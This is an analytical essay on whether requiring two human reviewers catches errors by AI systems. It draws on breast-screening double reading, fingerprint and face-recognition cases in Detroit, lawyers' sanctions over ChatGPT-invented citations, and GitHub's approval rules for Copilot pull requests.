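The gap between retyping and comparing by eye is too large to be chance, even with so few students. Part of the gap arose because the computer showed people where to look. A face matching system could give similar help if each officer had to choose a face from the list and the software flagged any difference. But a student who has typed the wrong digit can find the right one on the paper, while two officers who choose different faces can only look at the same two photographs again.

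At the opposite extreme, two people can watch the same work as it happens. Guidebooks from the US Department of Energy, which oversees nuclear weapons work, call this concurrent dual verification. They define it as actions by two people "at the same time and place, to separately confirm" a condition. Under this definition, people can confirm something "separately" while standing side by side, and a court could read the same word in the AI Act just as loosely.

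In *The Effect of Job Performance Aids on Quality Assurance*, Fosshage tested this arrangement at Sandia National Laboratories. Twenty-four novices watched an assembler build two Lego models and were told to speak up if they noticed a mistake. The assembler deliberately made 14. The observers caught 208 of the 333 mistakes in the experiment, or 62 percent, and a checklist made little difference.

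Whether observers caught a fault depended mostly on which fault it was. Almost everyone noticed when the right pieces were put together in the wrong arrangement, but only 2 of 24 noticed one of the pieces with the wrong markings. From these figures we can estimate how often two observers who never spoke to each other would both miss a fault. If their misses were independent, they would both miss 14 percent of the faults. Because the same faults are hard for everyone, they would both miss 25 percent, which corresponds to a correlation of nearly 0.5 that blinding the observers to each other wouldn't reduce.

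Adding more signatures has the same limit. Smith-Spark, Katz and colleagues, in *Reducing Human Error in the Quality Control Checking of Fresh Produce Labels*, describe a packing plant where three or four people in turn check each fruit label and sign a checklist. In March 2014, 5 percent of the recorded label errors got past all of them. Three independent checkers who each caught only 63 percent would have done as well. (The staff said they often corrected errors without recording them, so the true share may be lower.)

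### A million pairs of readings

The largest body of evidence on paired checkers comes from breast screening. In many European countries two trained readers examine each woman's mammograms, and the clinic recalls her for further tests if they see something suspicious. Readers examine the images without a machine's proposal, so these studies are about relying on a colleague.

A second radiologist finds cancers that the first one missed. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 Dutch screenings in which the second radiologist did not know the first one's opinion. The first radiologist alone would have recalled 3.0 percent of the women and found 6.2 cancers per 1,000. Adding the second raised recalls to 3.6 percent and cancers found to 7.0 per 1,000, which amounted to 82 more cancers and 530 more false alarms.

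Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, compared blinded and unblinded second readings for 1,119,191 women in England. The clinics' software could hide the first reader's opinion by showing only the word "Entered". The second reader was blinded for about a third of the women.

When the first reader wanted to recall a woman, second readers who could not see that opinion disagreed in 38.6 percent of cases, and those who could see it disagreed in 33.0 percent. It is as if those who saw the first opinion adopted it in one of every seven cases they would otherwise have disputed. When the first reader saw nothing wrong, seeing that opinion made no difference to how often the second reader wanted a recall. This could be because readers do not want to miss a cancer that a colleague has spotted. Police officers may feel something similar about a suspect,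 and under the EU's rule the first answer that a second officer sees is almost always a "yes".

The effect of blinding depends on what the clinic does when the readers disagree. Cooper and colleagues also describe Dutch research by Klompenhouwer and colleagues, in a programme that recalled every woman on whom the readers differed. The Dutch team later asked a third reader to decide which of those women should have been recalled. In the table, sensitivity is the share of all cancers for which the programme recalled the woman, counting cancers that appeared before the next screening.

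| | Recalled, unblinded | Recalled, blinded | Sensitivity, unblinded | Sensitivity, blinded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, every dispute leads to recall | 2.9% | 3.3% | 75.5% | 83.1% |
| Netherlands, third reader decides afterwards | 2.3% | 2.2% | 72.7% | 76.0% |
| England, clinics settle disputes | 4.16% | 3.96% | 82.6% | 82.4% |

Blinding the second checker to the first answer reveals more disagreements. If a screening programme recalls every woman whose result is disputed, blinding finds more cancers but also alarms more healthy women. If someone settles the disagreements first, blinding mainly spares women needless tests. In England, blinding with this extra step reduced recalls by about two per 1,000 women and barely changed the number of cancers found. Under the EU's rule, a disagreement blocks action, so blinding should lead police to act on fewer false matches but also to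 miss some true ones.

The English figures don't prove that blinding caused the difference. Most clinics chose one method or the other, and those that blinded their second readers may have employed better readers or served different women. First readers also recalled fewer women where the second reader was blinded (5.1 percent against 5.3), and blinding the second reader is unlikely to have changed what the first reader saw. However, results were similar in six clinics that used both methods.

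### Blinding as an option

Some systems hide the first opinion but let the second reader reveal it. De Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023), in *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, studied 83,265 screenings at a Scottish service that works this way. Second readers agreed more often with a first reader who had more years of experience than they did, and less often with one who had fewer. The records don't show who looked at the first opinion, but this pattern is hard to explain if nobody did.

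The study found no sign of harm, as pairs who agreed more found about as many cancers as pairs who agreed less. But it had only 11 readers and 712 cancers, and it didn't count cancers that surfaced between screenings, so it could easily have missed an effect. De Vries and colleagues suggest that new readers might start as unblinded second readers, because they would learn from an experienced colleague's opinions. Cymek suggests something similar, but with a colleague who is good but not perfect, so that trainees discover they have something to add.

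Blinding the second reader used to be awkward because readers worked on paper. *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* describes Dutch second readers in the 2000s who only tried not to look at the first opinion before deciding. A planned digital system would blind them and record each reader's score automatically. One southern region switched to blinded reading in 2015, according to *Predictors of re-attendance at biennial screening mammography following a false positive referral*. Face recognition has been digital from the start, so a police force should be able to hide a colleague's verdict with little more than a change to the screen.

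### Sending disputes to a third person

More disagreements mean more work for whoever resolves them. Take the earlier example of 800 true and 200 false matches, in which each checker gets 10 percent of the true ones and 20 percent of the false ones wrong, and suppose both judge every match. If their errors are independent, the number of cases they disagree on is

2 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 200 + 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 800 = 64 + 144 = 208.

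A third person, the arbiter, would have to review about one case in five. If the two checkers' errors had a correlation of 0.5, they would disagree on only 104 cases, so a light caseload for the arbiter may mean that the checkers are making the same errors. In the Scottish service, the pairs who agreed most also sent the fewest cases to arbitration.

The third person's accuracy then decides whether the extra work was worth it:

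| | False matches passed | True matches rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One checker | 40 | 80 |
| Two independent checkers who must both confirm | 8 | 152 |
| A third person, as accurate as the first two, settles disputes | 21 | 22 |
| A third person settles disputes by tossing a coin | 40 | 80 |

A competent arbiter recovers about 130 true matches and accepts 13 more false ones. With an arbiter who can only guess, the result is exactly the same as with one checker, but it takes more than twice the work. Real arbiters will perform somewhere in between, because disputed cases tend to be the hard ones. If two trained officers disagree about a blurred still, a third may have little more information to decide with.

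Arbiters seem useful in breast screening. In Cooper and colleagues' blinded group, clinics found 3,355 cancers. The first readers had flagged 3,066 of these and the second readers 3,226, so both readers must have flagged 2,937, and only one reader flagged the other 418. Under a rule that required two confirmations, like the EU's, clinics would have missed those 418, one cancer in eight, unless someone had reviewed the disputes.

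Two confirmations out of three would appear to satisfy the wording of the AI Act. A force that names its arbiter in advance would also not be tempted to keep asking colleagues until two say yes. It would still have to decide whether to show the arbiter who gave each answer. The Scottish arbiters see both earlier assessments, so they know where to look, but they can also side with the more senior reader.

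### Talking it over

Advocates of blinding like consensus least of all the designs, and some evidence supports them. In the trial by Douglass and colleagues, some nurses who had noticed a problem let a colleague reassure them. The Scottish readers deferred to more experienced colleagues even without talking to them. In a police station, a constable who thinks the ears differ may defer to a sergeant who has made two hundred identifications, even if the sergeant has not looked at the ears.

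But conversation can also bring in information that two separate answers leave out. An officer who says "the mole is on the other cheek" gives a colleague something to check, which a bare "no" does not. In Johnson and colleagues' study, students who worked with someone reading aloud left few errors behind. Johnson and colleagues also cite research by Nihei and colleagues in which collaboration made proofreaders more likely to detect errors. Working in pairs also improved face matching in Dowsett and Burton's study, though mostly because the pairs followed the better partner.

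Much therefore depends on whether the person who prevails is right or just confident. The better argument has a good chance of winning if it rests on something both people can see, such as a mole. But rank or confidence may decide the matter if they are judging by an overall impression of a face, because neither can point to specific evidence.

In the English screening trial, 33 of the 46 centres settled disagreements by discussion in a group of two or more readers, and 13 left them to a third reader. Cooper and colleagues count both as arbitration, so their results don't show which works better.

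Groups can also overrule two people who agree. Frost, Dalgleish and colleagues (2022), in *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology Annual Scientific Meeting*, describe a breast unit in Bath that discusses its proposed recalls at a weekly meeting, even when both readers agreed. Over 18 months the meeting discussed 395 patients and decided that 183 needed no further tests. Of the 212 it recalled, 51 had cancer. The meeting spared many women a frightening appointment, but we can't tell from these figures alone whether any of the 183 had cancer.

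Checkers can work blind and still talk. Two officers can each enter an answer and a reason before seeing the other's, and talk only if their answers differ. This puts the junior officer's doubt on record before the sergeant speaks.

### When one of the readers is a machine

Software has also begun to replace some human readings in breast screening. The Swedish MASAI trial (main results published in 2025 and 2026) randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI support. The software scored each examination for risk. Most examinations went to one radiologist, and those with the highest scores went to two. The software also marked suspicious areas. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under ordinary double reading, and did 44 percent fewer readings. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common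 with AI support (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76 without it).

This design thoroughly primed the human readers, and it beat two people working without software. The result makes it hard to argue that a human should never see a machine's proposal. A good detector can do more good by pointing out what people overlook than harm by influencing them. The trial doesn't show what a second human would have added to the AI-supported readings made by a single radiologist.

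In a Stockholm study published in 2023, software replaced one of the two radiologists. Among about 55,600 women, one radiologist and the software together found 261 cancers, while two radiologists found 250. One possible reason is that a person and a program tend to miss different things, as Mueller and colleagues' face matching results also suggest.

Neither study is a model for the EU's rule, which requires two people. The consequences of errors also differ. Further tests usually clear a woman whom the software wrongly flags, but a man it wrongly identifies may be jailed before anyone finds better evidence. De Vries and colleagues also cite research in which a wrong AI opinion swayed radiologists at every level of experience, especially the inexperienced.

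### Fingerprints and the order of looking

Fingerprint examiners have much the same problem as face checkers, because a database search gives them a list of the most similar prints. In 2004 the FBI searched for a print found on a bag of detonators after the Madrid train bombings. One of the 20 candidates was Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. An examiner decided that the print was his, and two colleagues who knew this conclusion confirmed it. The FBI arrested Mayfield and held him for two weeks, until Spanish police matched the print to another man.

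The US Justice Department's inspector general later found several causes. The two prints were unusually similar. After the examiners had seen Mayfield's clear print, they began to find its details in the smudged one, where they didn't exist. The verifiers also knew the first examiner's conclusion. Blind verification, in which the second examiner doesn't know the first one's conclusion or even that there was one, addresses only this last cause. A court-appointed expert who had not worked on the original identification also agreed that the print was Mayfield's.

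Still, independent examiners rarely seem to make the same false identification. In 2011 Ulery and colleagues published a test in which 169 examiners each judged about 100 pairs of prints. They wrongly matched prints from different people in 0.1 percent of comparisons, and no two examiners did so on the same pair. They wrongly excluded true matches far more often, in 7.5 percent of comparisons, and a second examiner would have caught most but not all of those errors. Six false matches are too few to rule out that some lookalikes would fool two people in a row, as Mayfield's print fooled four.

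To deal with the imagined details, some forensic scientists recommend a fixed order of examination called linear sequential unmasking. The examiner first studies the print from the crime scene alone and records its features. The examiner then sees the suspect's print, and any later change to the record stays visible.

An officer checking a face match could work the same way. The officer would first open the still from the shop camera and write down what it shows, such as a broad nose, a possible scar, and ears too blurred to describe. The officer would then see the candidate's photograph, next the software's score, and finally the colleague's answer. An officer who had already written "can't tell whether that is a scar or a shadow" would be less likely to see a scar just because the candidate has one.

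## What happened where police required a second reviewer?

The Detroit Police Department has required more reviewers than the EU's rule since 2019, and lawsuits over wrongful arrests have revealed some of what those reviewers did. BridgeDetroit, a local news outlet, reported that the department bought face recognition software for $1 million in 2017 and used it for nearly two years without a policy. The department's first directive, *Facial Recognition* (2019), took effect in September 2019. Under the directive, every search "must be corroborated by at least two examiners and one supervisor", and all of them must sign.

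The Perpetual Line-Up's *Model Face Recognition Use Policy* for American police already included peer review, and Detroit's definition of an examiner repeats much of that policy's wording. The Detroit Board of Police Commissioners (2019), which oversees the department, also wanted a supervisor to review all peer evaluations.

"Corroborated" is as vague as the EU's "separately verified". According to a presentation by the Detroit Police Department (2024), one analyst runs the search and compares the faces. If this analyst finds a possible candidate, a second analyst reviews the results, and if the second agrees, a supervisor reviews them too. The second analyst therefore knows that a colleague has found a possible candidate, and the supervisor knows that two analysts agree. The directive doesn't require either reviewer to go back to the full list of candidates. A violation counts as major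 misconduct, for which the penalty is dismissal, but a missing signature is much easier to prove than a careless review.

### Three people accept the same stranger

Detroit police already required a second reviewer when they arrested Porcha Woodruff in February 2023. A man had reported being robbed of his car at gunpoint after spending time with a woman he didn't know. A petrol station's camera then filmed a woman returning his stolen phone, and the lead detective sent stills from the video for a facial recognition search.

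According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), the search returned 73 candidates, and an investigator, Nathan Howell, narrowed them down to Woodruff. An analyst peer-reviewed his choice, and a manager of the unit confirmed it. So the required review took place, at least on paper, but all three accepted a false match.

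It isn't known whether the second and third reviewers went through all 73 faces or only compared Woodruff's photograph with the still. The court found no evidence of how Howell made his choice. The detective's expert witness described an FBI-sponsored training course, but not the method Howell or the analyst used.

The picture was a poor screenshot from a security camera, and the woman's hat hid her forehead, eyebrows and hairline. Nobody knows whether she was in the database, so all 73 candidates may have been wrong. Three careful people could have made the same mistake with such a picture, but so could one careful person and two who trusted him. The case shows that three people can sign off on a mistake, but not whether the cause was social loafing or correlated errors.

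### What the second reviewer received by email

More is known about the review of the search that led to the arrest of Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongly accused of stealing from a Shinola shop. The Michigan State Police ran that search in March 2019, six months before Detroit's directive took effect, but they had their own peer review. In the *Videotaped Deposition of Jennifer Coulson* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2023), the examiner explained under oath how it worked.

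Coulson's system ran the picture through three algorithms. One searched an FBI database and returned nothing. The other two, from the companies NEC and Rank One, searched the same state database of driver's licences and police photographs, and each returned 243 faces. Williams was ninth on Rank One's list but didn't appear on NEC's, so NEC's algorithm had apparently rated at least 243 other photographs as closer matches to the thief. Coulson knew he was missing from NEC's list, but she told a lawyer that she had done nothing with the information.

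Coulson compared the faces feature by feature and found many similarities, from the tips of the ears to the shape of the nostrils. (The lawyer had asked her only for the similarities, so her answer doesn't prove that she overlooked differences.) She then emailed a report to Angela Yankowski, her supervisor's supervisor, for peer review. Yankowski agreed with the match without receiving the two lists or Coulson's notes on the comparison. Sending the lists was "not our practice", Coulson said.

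A required second review took place here too, and nothing suggests that Yankowski was lazy or deferred to a superior. She had no notes to sway her, so she may well have compared the two faces afresh. But the email she received didn't include the lists, so even a more diligent reviewer couldn't have seen from it that one algorithm had disagreed or that eight other people had ranked above Williams.

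Detroit's current report form gives reviewers more information. It is part of the settlement of Williams's lawsuit, which the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan put into effect in its *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024). Examiners must list anything about the picture that makes the search less reliable, such as low light or a partly covered face. They must also state how many other photographs of the candidate are in the database and when each was taken. A reviewer can now notice if a man has six photographs on file and only the oldest resembles the suspect. But the form has no field for the candidate's rank or for a second algorithm's result, the two facts that might have made Yankowski hesitate.

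### The line-up repeats the mistake

In both cases the match was only supposed to be a lead. Coulson testified that her comparison was meant to give the police someone to investigate further, and that no one in Detroit contacted her about Williams afterwards. So each arrest also required a failure after the match, which a second comparison of the faces could not have prevented.

In Woodruff's case, that failure was a photo line-up. The day after the search, a detective showed the robbed man her picture among those of other women, and he picked her. He had spent hours with the real suspect, but his choice was weaker independent evidence than it seemed. The software had selected Woodruff from a whole database because she resembled that suspect, while a detective had chosen the other women by hand. Even if the match was false, she was likely to be the closest lookalike in the line-up. Detroit's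 police chief compared this to putting "a suspect's twin in a lineup", according to Biometric Update's *Detroit police change facial recognition procedure as falsely accused woman sues*.

Some made-up figures show how much evidence is lost. Suppose a witness picks the real culprit from a line-up 60 percent of the time, and picks an innocent suspect whom the police found by ordinary means 10 percent of the time. The witness is six times as likely to pick a guilty suspect as an innocent one. If the police thought beforehand that there was a 50 percent chance of guilt, the pick raises it to 86 percent. If the innocent suspect is instead a lookalike whom the witness would pick 40 percent of the time, the ratio falls to 1.5, and the pick raises the chance of guilt only to 60 percent.

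The court found that the line-up contained a police photograph from 2015, although Biometric Update reported that it contained the photograph the software had matched. Using a different photograph hardly made the line-up a better check on the software's match, because a woman who looks like the suspect in one picture will probably look like her in another.

A police captain then approved the detective's request for an arrest warrant, a prosecutor authorised it and a magistrate signed it. Reviewers of a warrant request usually check whether the stated evidence is sufficient, and a lead plus an eyewitness may have seemed enough. Police also had information from a man they had arrested driving the stolen car. He looked at a picture of the woman, called her Trinidad and said they were friends on Facebook.

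According to the detective, she realised Woodruff was the wrong person as soon as she saw her in custody. Woodruff was eight months pregnant and the woman in the video was not. The detective said she couldn't disregard a valid warrant, and when she told the magistrate about the mistake, she learned that only a prosecutor or a judge could dismiss it. Woodruff was released that evening and went to hospital with contractions, and the case against her lasted another 19 days. Under the AI Act, checkers should have the authority to override the system. The detective was the one person who had recognised the error, but she no longer had that authority because a warrant had been issued on the basis of the match.

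### What Detroit changed

Detroit responded mostly by changing what happens after a match. The clause on the double check, by two examiners and a supervisor, is nearly the same in the 2024 directive as in the 2019 one. In August 2023 the Detroit Police Department's *Facial Recognition* (2023) began requiring written approval from two commanding officers before an arrest or a warrant request. The settlement with Williams, which the court can enforce for four years, then restricted line-ups and required other evidence.

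The table estimates what each of the current rules would have done for Woodruff.

| Current Detroit rule | Likely effect in Woodruff's case |
|---|---|
| Two examiners and a supervisor approve the match | None, since all three reviewers approved it |
| The line-up may not include an image from the face search | None, since the line-up used another photograph of her |
| The officer presenting the line-up doesn't know who the suspect is and shows one photograph at a time | Small, since she would still have been the lookalike |
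| Two commanding officers approve the arrest or warrant request | Uncertain, since a captain had already approved it |
| A supervisor confirms independent evidence before any line-up | Probably no line-up |
| A match and a line-up together are not enough for an arrest | Probably no arrest |

The last two rules help because they require a different kind of evidence, such as phone records or DNA. They also avoid a problem with choosing the other people in the line-up. Detroit's police must not use people who look so much like the suspect that even an acquaintance might confuse them. This restriction makes sense if a fingerprint led to the suspect, but it leaves someone wrongly picked for resembling the culprit as the closest lookalike in the line-up.

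It's less clear how the line-up went wrong in Williams's case. The ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition* attributes every wrongful arrest involving the technology in Detroit to line-ups based only on face recognition leads. But according to Criminal Legal News, a prosecutor said that a witness from the shop had never been asked to look at a line-up. These accounts can both be true if someone other than an eyewitness picked Williams out. Under the settlement, police can now show line-ups only to people who saw the suspect in person.

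A limit on searches would have protected Williams without any review. Since 2019, Detroit has allowed searches only for violent crimes and the most serious home invasions. BridgeDetroit's *10 things Detroiters should know about DPD's facial recognition policy* points out that this rule would have ruled out the search that led to Williams and the one in the Oliver case.

### Cases with no known reviewer

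Detroit police arrested Oliver in July 2019 on suspicion of snatching a phone and held him for more than two days. A detective had searched with a distorted still that didn't clearly show the culprit's face, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Oliver v. City of Detroit*. The case can't count as a failure of a second reviewer, because the arrest came before Detroit's directive and the account doesn't establish whether anyone reviewed the match.

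The same caution applies to Alvi Choudhury's arrest in England. The police mentioned only the investigating officers' visual assessment, so it is unclear whether a trained user had also compared the faces, as British police say is required. If one had, both checks failed, but if the force skipped that comparison, the case would be an argument for enforcing the rule.

Sometimes people dispute whether police used face recognition at all. Biometric Update's *Detroit police sued over alleged facial recognition use in another wrongful arrest* reports that a woman blames a false match for her arrest, while the police say they didn't use the technology in her case.

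### How many matches did reviewers reject?

To judge the second reviewer, we would need to know how many matches the first examiner proposed and how many of those the second reviewer rejected. Detroit does not publish these figures, though it may publish more than many forces do. The first two rows below come from the Detroit Police Department's *Facial Recognition & License Plate Readers* (2025), and the last column is the difference between the other two columns.

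| Year | Searches | Possible matches | Searches without a possible match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 102 | 40 | 62 |
| 2024 | 27 | 15 | 12 |
| 2025 | 9 | not given | not given |

The 2025 figure comes from Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*.

The 62 searches in 2023 without a possible match could have ended that way because the first examiner found nobody who looked right or because a colleague overruled that examiner's choice. The directive requires weekly reports on the number of leads and the number of searches without one, but it doesn't require the department to separate these two reasons, so the total doesn't show how many choices a second reviewer rejected.

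The information may not exist for the Michigan State Police. Coulson testified that she writes up her comparisons only when they produce a lead. If other examiners do the same, nobody can count the faces they rejected.

Known wrongful arrests can't show how many false matches second reviewers catch. When a reviewer rejects a false match, the person in the photograph never hears about it and has no reason to sue. Imagine two police forces that each arrest three innocent people after false matches. In the first, examiners proposed 30 false matches and second reviewers rejected 27. In the second, examiners proposed three and the reviewers rejected none. The reviewers caught 90 percent of the errors in one force and none in the other, but the newspapers would report three wrongful arrests in each.

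This makes second reviewers look worse than they are, but other cases that would make them look worse stay hidden. A false match can pass every reviewer and do no visible harm if a detective finds an alibi before an arrest. Some people are arrested and never learn why. The *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2024), filed in Woodruff's case, cites a Washington Post investigation of more than 1,000 criminal cases in 15 states, which found that police routinely failed to tell defendants they had used the software.

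Detroit's figures support only a very weak estimate of the share of matches that were false. If the 40 possible matches of 2023 include Woodruff's, at least one of them, or 2.5 percent, was false. The true share could be far higher, because nobody has reported how many of the other 39 were right. Even knowing how many of the 40 were false wouldn't show how many false matches the second examiner had stopped.

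The settlement also required an audit of past cases, going back to February 2017, in which a face recognition lead was followed by an arrest or a warrant. Auditors had to check whether independent evidence supported each arrest or warrant and notify prosecutors if it didn't. The audit could uncover more people in Woodruff's position, but it leaves out every match that a reviewer rejected.

Searches fell by 91 percent between 2023 and 2025, a drop that Biometric Update attributes partly to the settlement. The two-examiner rule is unlikely to explain the drop, because it had been in force since 2019. Fewer searches should mean fewer wrongful arrests, even if the reviewers are no better at comparing faces.

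### Delay, staffing and false reassurance

Review caused little delay in Woodruff's case, though police could object that a second reviewer takes time while a dangerous suspect is free. The detective requested the search on 1 February, Howell ran it the next day, and the robbed man viewed the line-up on 3 February. Three people had reviewed the match by then, and the arrest came almost two weeks later. Detectives working from a still image can usually wait a few hours for a colleague, unlike officers using a live camera.

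Staffing was not a major obstacle in Detroit, because there were only 15 possible matches in 2024, about one every three and a half weeks. A busier system would need more people. The British national database is searched 25,000 times a month. If each search produced one match for a second person to check, and each check took five minutes, the checks would take about 2,100 hours a month, which is full-time work for about 13 people across the whole country. This estimate excludes the time spent finding a free colleague, and a careful comparison may take much longer than five minutes.

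The police have a better argument in the harm done by losing true matches. Biometric Update reports that two researchers affiliated with Georgia State University have written that homicide rates fell significantly in American places where police use face recognition. Homicide can fall for many other reasons. But if the technology helps solve murders, a rule that blocks true matches or discourages searches also harms people, and they are as hard to identify as the people a reviewer saves from arrest.

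Critics worry that a review makes a doubtful match look reliable. The ACLU gave the court research suggesting that human review may not correct the technology's flaws and may even worsen them. Howell and the analyst who approved his choice were both wrong about Woodruff, but the detective's defence used the review much as critics fear. It argued that Howell's FBI training had enabled him to narrow the candidates to one, and that the analyst had similar training.

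The judge found the ACLU's arguments about the technology's limits compelling but didn't rule on them, because Woodruff's lawyer had declined to adopt them. In August 2025, she ruled that the detective was not liable, because the detective had obtained a warrant and Woodruff had not shown that the detective lied or recklessly left out important facts to get it. Woodruff's lawyer planned to appeal, according to Michigan Public (2025). Detroit, which paid Williams $300,000, had offered Woodruff a settlement, but the two sides couldn't agree.

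Still, a recorded review gives lawyers someone to question. Williams's lawyers could ask Coulson under oath what she had sent the second reviewer, and her answers exposed a weakness that Yankowski's approval alone would have hidden.

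## Do two reviewers catch errors in AI-written text and code?

The Detroit reviewers only had to decide whether two photographs showed the same person. Someone who reviews an AI-written legal brief or computer program may have hundreds of lines to read, and the mistake could be in any of them or could be something the AI left out.

A long text gives a second reviewer more to catch. Suppose a brief contains nine false citations and a reviewer catches each one 90 percent of the time. If we treat the nine as separate chances, at least one gets past a lone reviewer with probability

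1 − 0.9^9 ≈ 0.61.

A second, independent reviewer lowers this to about 9 percent. With the correlation of 0.3 from the earlier examples, the figure is about 29 percent. But both figures assume the two people read everything. If they split the brief, or each assumes the other has checked the citations, one or both may never check the passage that contains an error.

Mistakes in text and code are often easier to prove than a false match. A lawyer can find out within minutes that a cited case doesn't exist, and a programmer can run the code. So two lawyers who miss an invented case can't easily blame the difficulty of the task.

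It is also less clear who the first checker is. A colleague may count the prompt writer's reading of the AI's answer as the first check, but the prompt writer may have only skimmed the answer because the colleague was going to read it.

### Groups with an AI adviser

*Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) is an early comparison of groups and individuals using an AI system to assess how likely people were to commit another crime. Among other results, the groups made fairer decisions by a criterion called accuracy equality, which compares how accurate decisions are for different kinds of people, such as those of different races. A group can do better on this criterion without catching more of the AI's mistakes if it spreads its errors more evenly across those kinds of people.

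The groups were also willing to give the AI more credit when they decided correctly. This may mean that they shifted some responsibility to the machine, as some of Skitka's students did, but people can credit an adviser for a right answer and still check carefully for wrong ones.

A second opinion doesn't automatically help, because people can trust AI too much or too little. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), a study of second opinions, cites research in which people followed a model that made sizable mistakes, and other research in which they rejected highly accurate recommendations. A sceptical colleague reduces overreliance on AI but may also lead people to reject correct recommendations more often.

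Chiang, Lu and colleagues say in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* that groups don't always use AI help appropriately either. They examine a possible remedy, a language model that argues against the prevailing view. Natali et al. (2026) distinguish groups that deliberate first from groups that start with the AI's advice, and have each member decide alone before the group deliberates. They call their study the first of its kind to assess how far AI misleads groups and how far groups reject its advice.

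Research on this question is therefore new. Predicting whether someone will reoffend is also a single judgment, like matching a face, so the reoffending experiment is weak evidence about whether two people would both read a long document to the end.

### Citations that six lawyers didn't check

Court records contain sworn accounts of who read what, though they are less controlled than experiments. *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a sanctions order from the federal court in northern Alabama, concerns two motions that lawyers filed for a former head of the state's prisons. The motions contained five citations that ChatGPT had invented. William Cranford drafted both motions and sent them to his supervisors, Matthew Reeves and William Lunsford. Reeves added the five citations. Cranford then checked the revisions for grammar and typing errors and filed the motions.

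Lunsford never reviewed the first motion. He scanned the second on a Sunday night, looking mainly at the facts and the headings, and approved it within about fifteen minutes. He told the court that he would have reviewed it in more detail "if I was the sole reviewing attorney". He came very close to describing social loafing, because he compared his effort with what he would have done alone.

Something similar had happened a month earlier in *Lacey v. State Farm*, an insurance dispute. Trent Copeland used AI tools to prepare an outline and emailed it to Keian Vahedy and Ryan Keech at another law firm without telling them about the AI. Vahedy wrote a ten-page brief from the outline. About nine of its 27 citations were wrong, and at least two of the cases didn't exist, according to an order filed in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025).

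| Lawyer | Part in the filing | Explanation for not checking the citations |
|---|---|---|
| Reeves | Added citations from ChatGPT | Called it a serious error in judgment |
| Cranford | Drafted and filed both motions | Doesn't normally check citations that his supervisors add |
| Lunsford | Scanned the second motion | Reeves had already reviewed it |
| Copeland | Wrote the outline with AI tools | Assumed that somebody had checked the final brief |
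| Vahedy | Wrote the brief from the outline | Believed that Copeland's citations were already checked |
| Keech | Made general comments on a draft | Presumed that someone would check citations before filing |

Cranford, Lunsford, Vahedy and Keech all said they didn't know the citations came from an AI tool. They were relying on a colleague, so automation bias can't explain why they skipped the check. Most of them also did some work. Vahedy, for example, verified every case he had found himself. But each looked at a different part of the document, and nobody looked at the citations the AI had supplied.

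The number of names on a filing didn't show how many lawyers had read it. The first Alabama motion listed four lawyers, two of whom hadn't reviewed it. The second listed a lawyer who didn't know it existed. The court found that Lunsford, like Cranford and Reeves, had assumed that the draft was true or that someone else would check it.

### How much the court cases prove

The people who gave these explanations were facing punishment, and trusting a colleague sounds better than not bothering to check. But Lunsford's admission did not help him, because the court treated it as further evidence that he had neglected his duty.

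Rank is another possible cause, since Cranford left his supervisors' citations alone and Vahedy trusted the most senior lawyer on his team. But neither describes being afraid to raise a disagreement, and since they never checked the work, they had no doubts to hold back.

Lack of time explains only part of it. Copeland was preparing for a trial, and the California lawyers were hurrying to meet a noon deadline. But a spot check would have taken little time. If someone had picked five of the 27 citations at random and compared them with the sources, the chance of hitting at least one of the nine bad ones was

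1 − (18 × 17 × 16 × 15 × 14) / (27 × 26 × 25 × 24 × 23) ≈ 0.89.

Some of those nine errors were minor, such as a wrong page number, so finding one might not have exposed the whole problem. In the Alabama case, the court thought that even the most cursory investigation would quickly have revealed the problem.

The lawyers' trust had also served them well until then. After the Alabama hearing, an outside firm checked more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings on which these lawyers or two of their colleagues had appeared since April 2023, and found no other invented citations. A lawyer on that team who looked up every citation would have found nothing invented for two years. People in the Berlin experiments became less careful in much the same way when their partner made almost no errors.

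People outside the teams found the fakes. In Alabama, the opposing side found them, and it had a strong reason to look for mistakes. In California, it was the special master, a retired judge whom the court had appointed to handle disputes over evidence. He found the brief persuasive and looked up the cases to learn more.

The special master emailed the lawyers about two citations that he couldn't confirm. They removed those two and sent the brief back the same day with about half a dozen other errors still in it. Keech explained that he had been confident the problem was limited to what the special master had found. Copeland, Keech and Vahedy each went through the whole brief only after they were ordered to explain themselves, and all three then listed the same ten citations for correction. They compared notes, so these were not three independent checks, but the lawyers were clearly able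 to find the errors once each of them had to look.

The Alabama court publicly reprimanded Reeves, Cranford and Lunsford, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. The special master in the California case called the episode "a collective debacle", ordered the two firms to pay $31,100 and punished no individual lawyer. If Cheng's model is right, punishing lawyers individually gives each one more reason to check than a penalty that the firms share.

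Two cases can't show how common this is, because court records contain only the failures, as with the wrongful arrests in Detroit.

### Who may approve an agent's code

Software companies have more formal rules about second readers than these law firms had. A programmer who wants to change a shared program usually submits a pull request, a set of proposed changes that colleagues can read, comment on and approve before someone merges them. AI agents can now write an entire pull request.

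GitHub, a widely used site for storing and reviewing code, has its own AI agent, Copilot. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, if a project requires approvals, another reviewer must approve a pull request by Copilot because "your approval" doesn't count. In an earlier version, GitHub specified that "your" referred to the person who had asked Copilot for the change.

The rule prevents people from approving their own requests, but it doesn't guarantee that two people will check the code. A project may require only one approval, or none. If it requires one, only the colleague who gives it has to look at the code, and the person who wrote the prompt may merge it without reading it.

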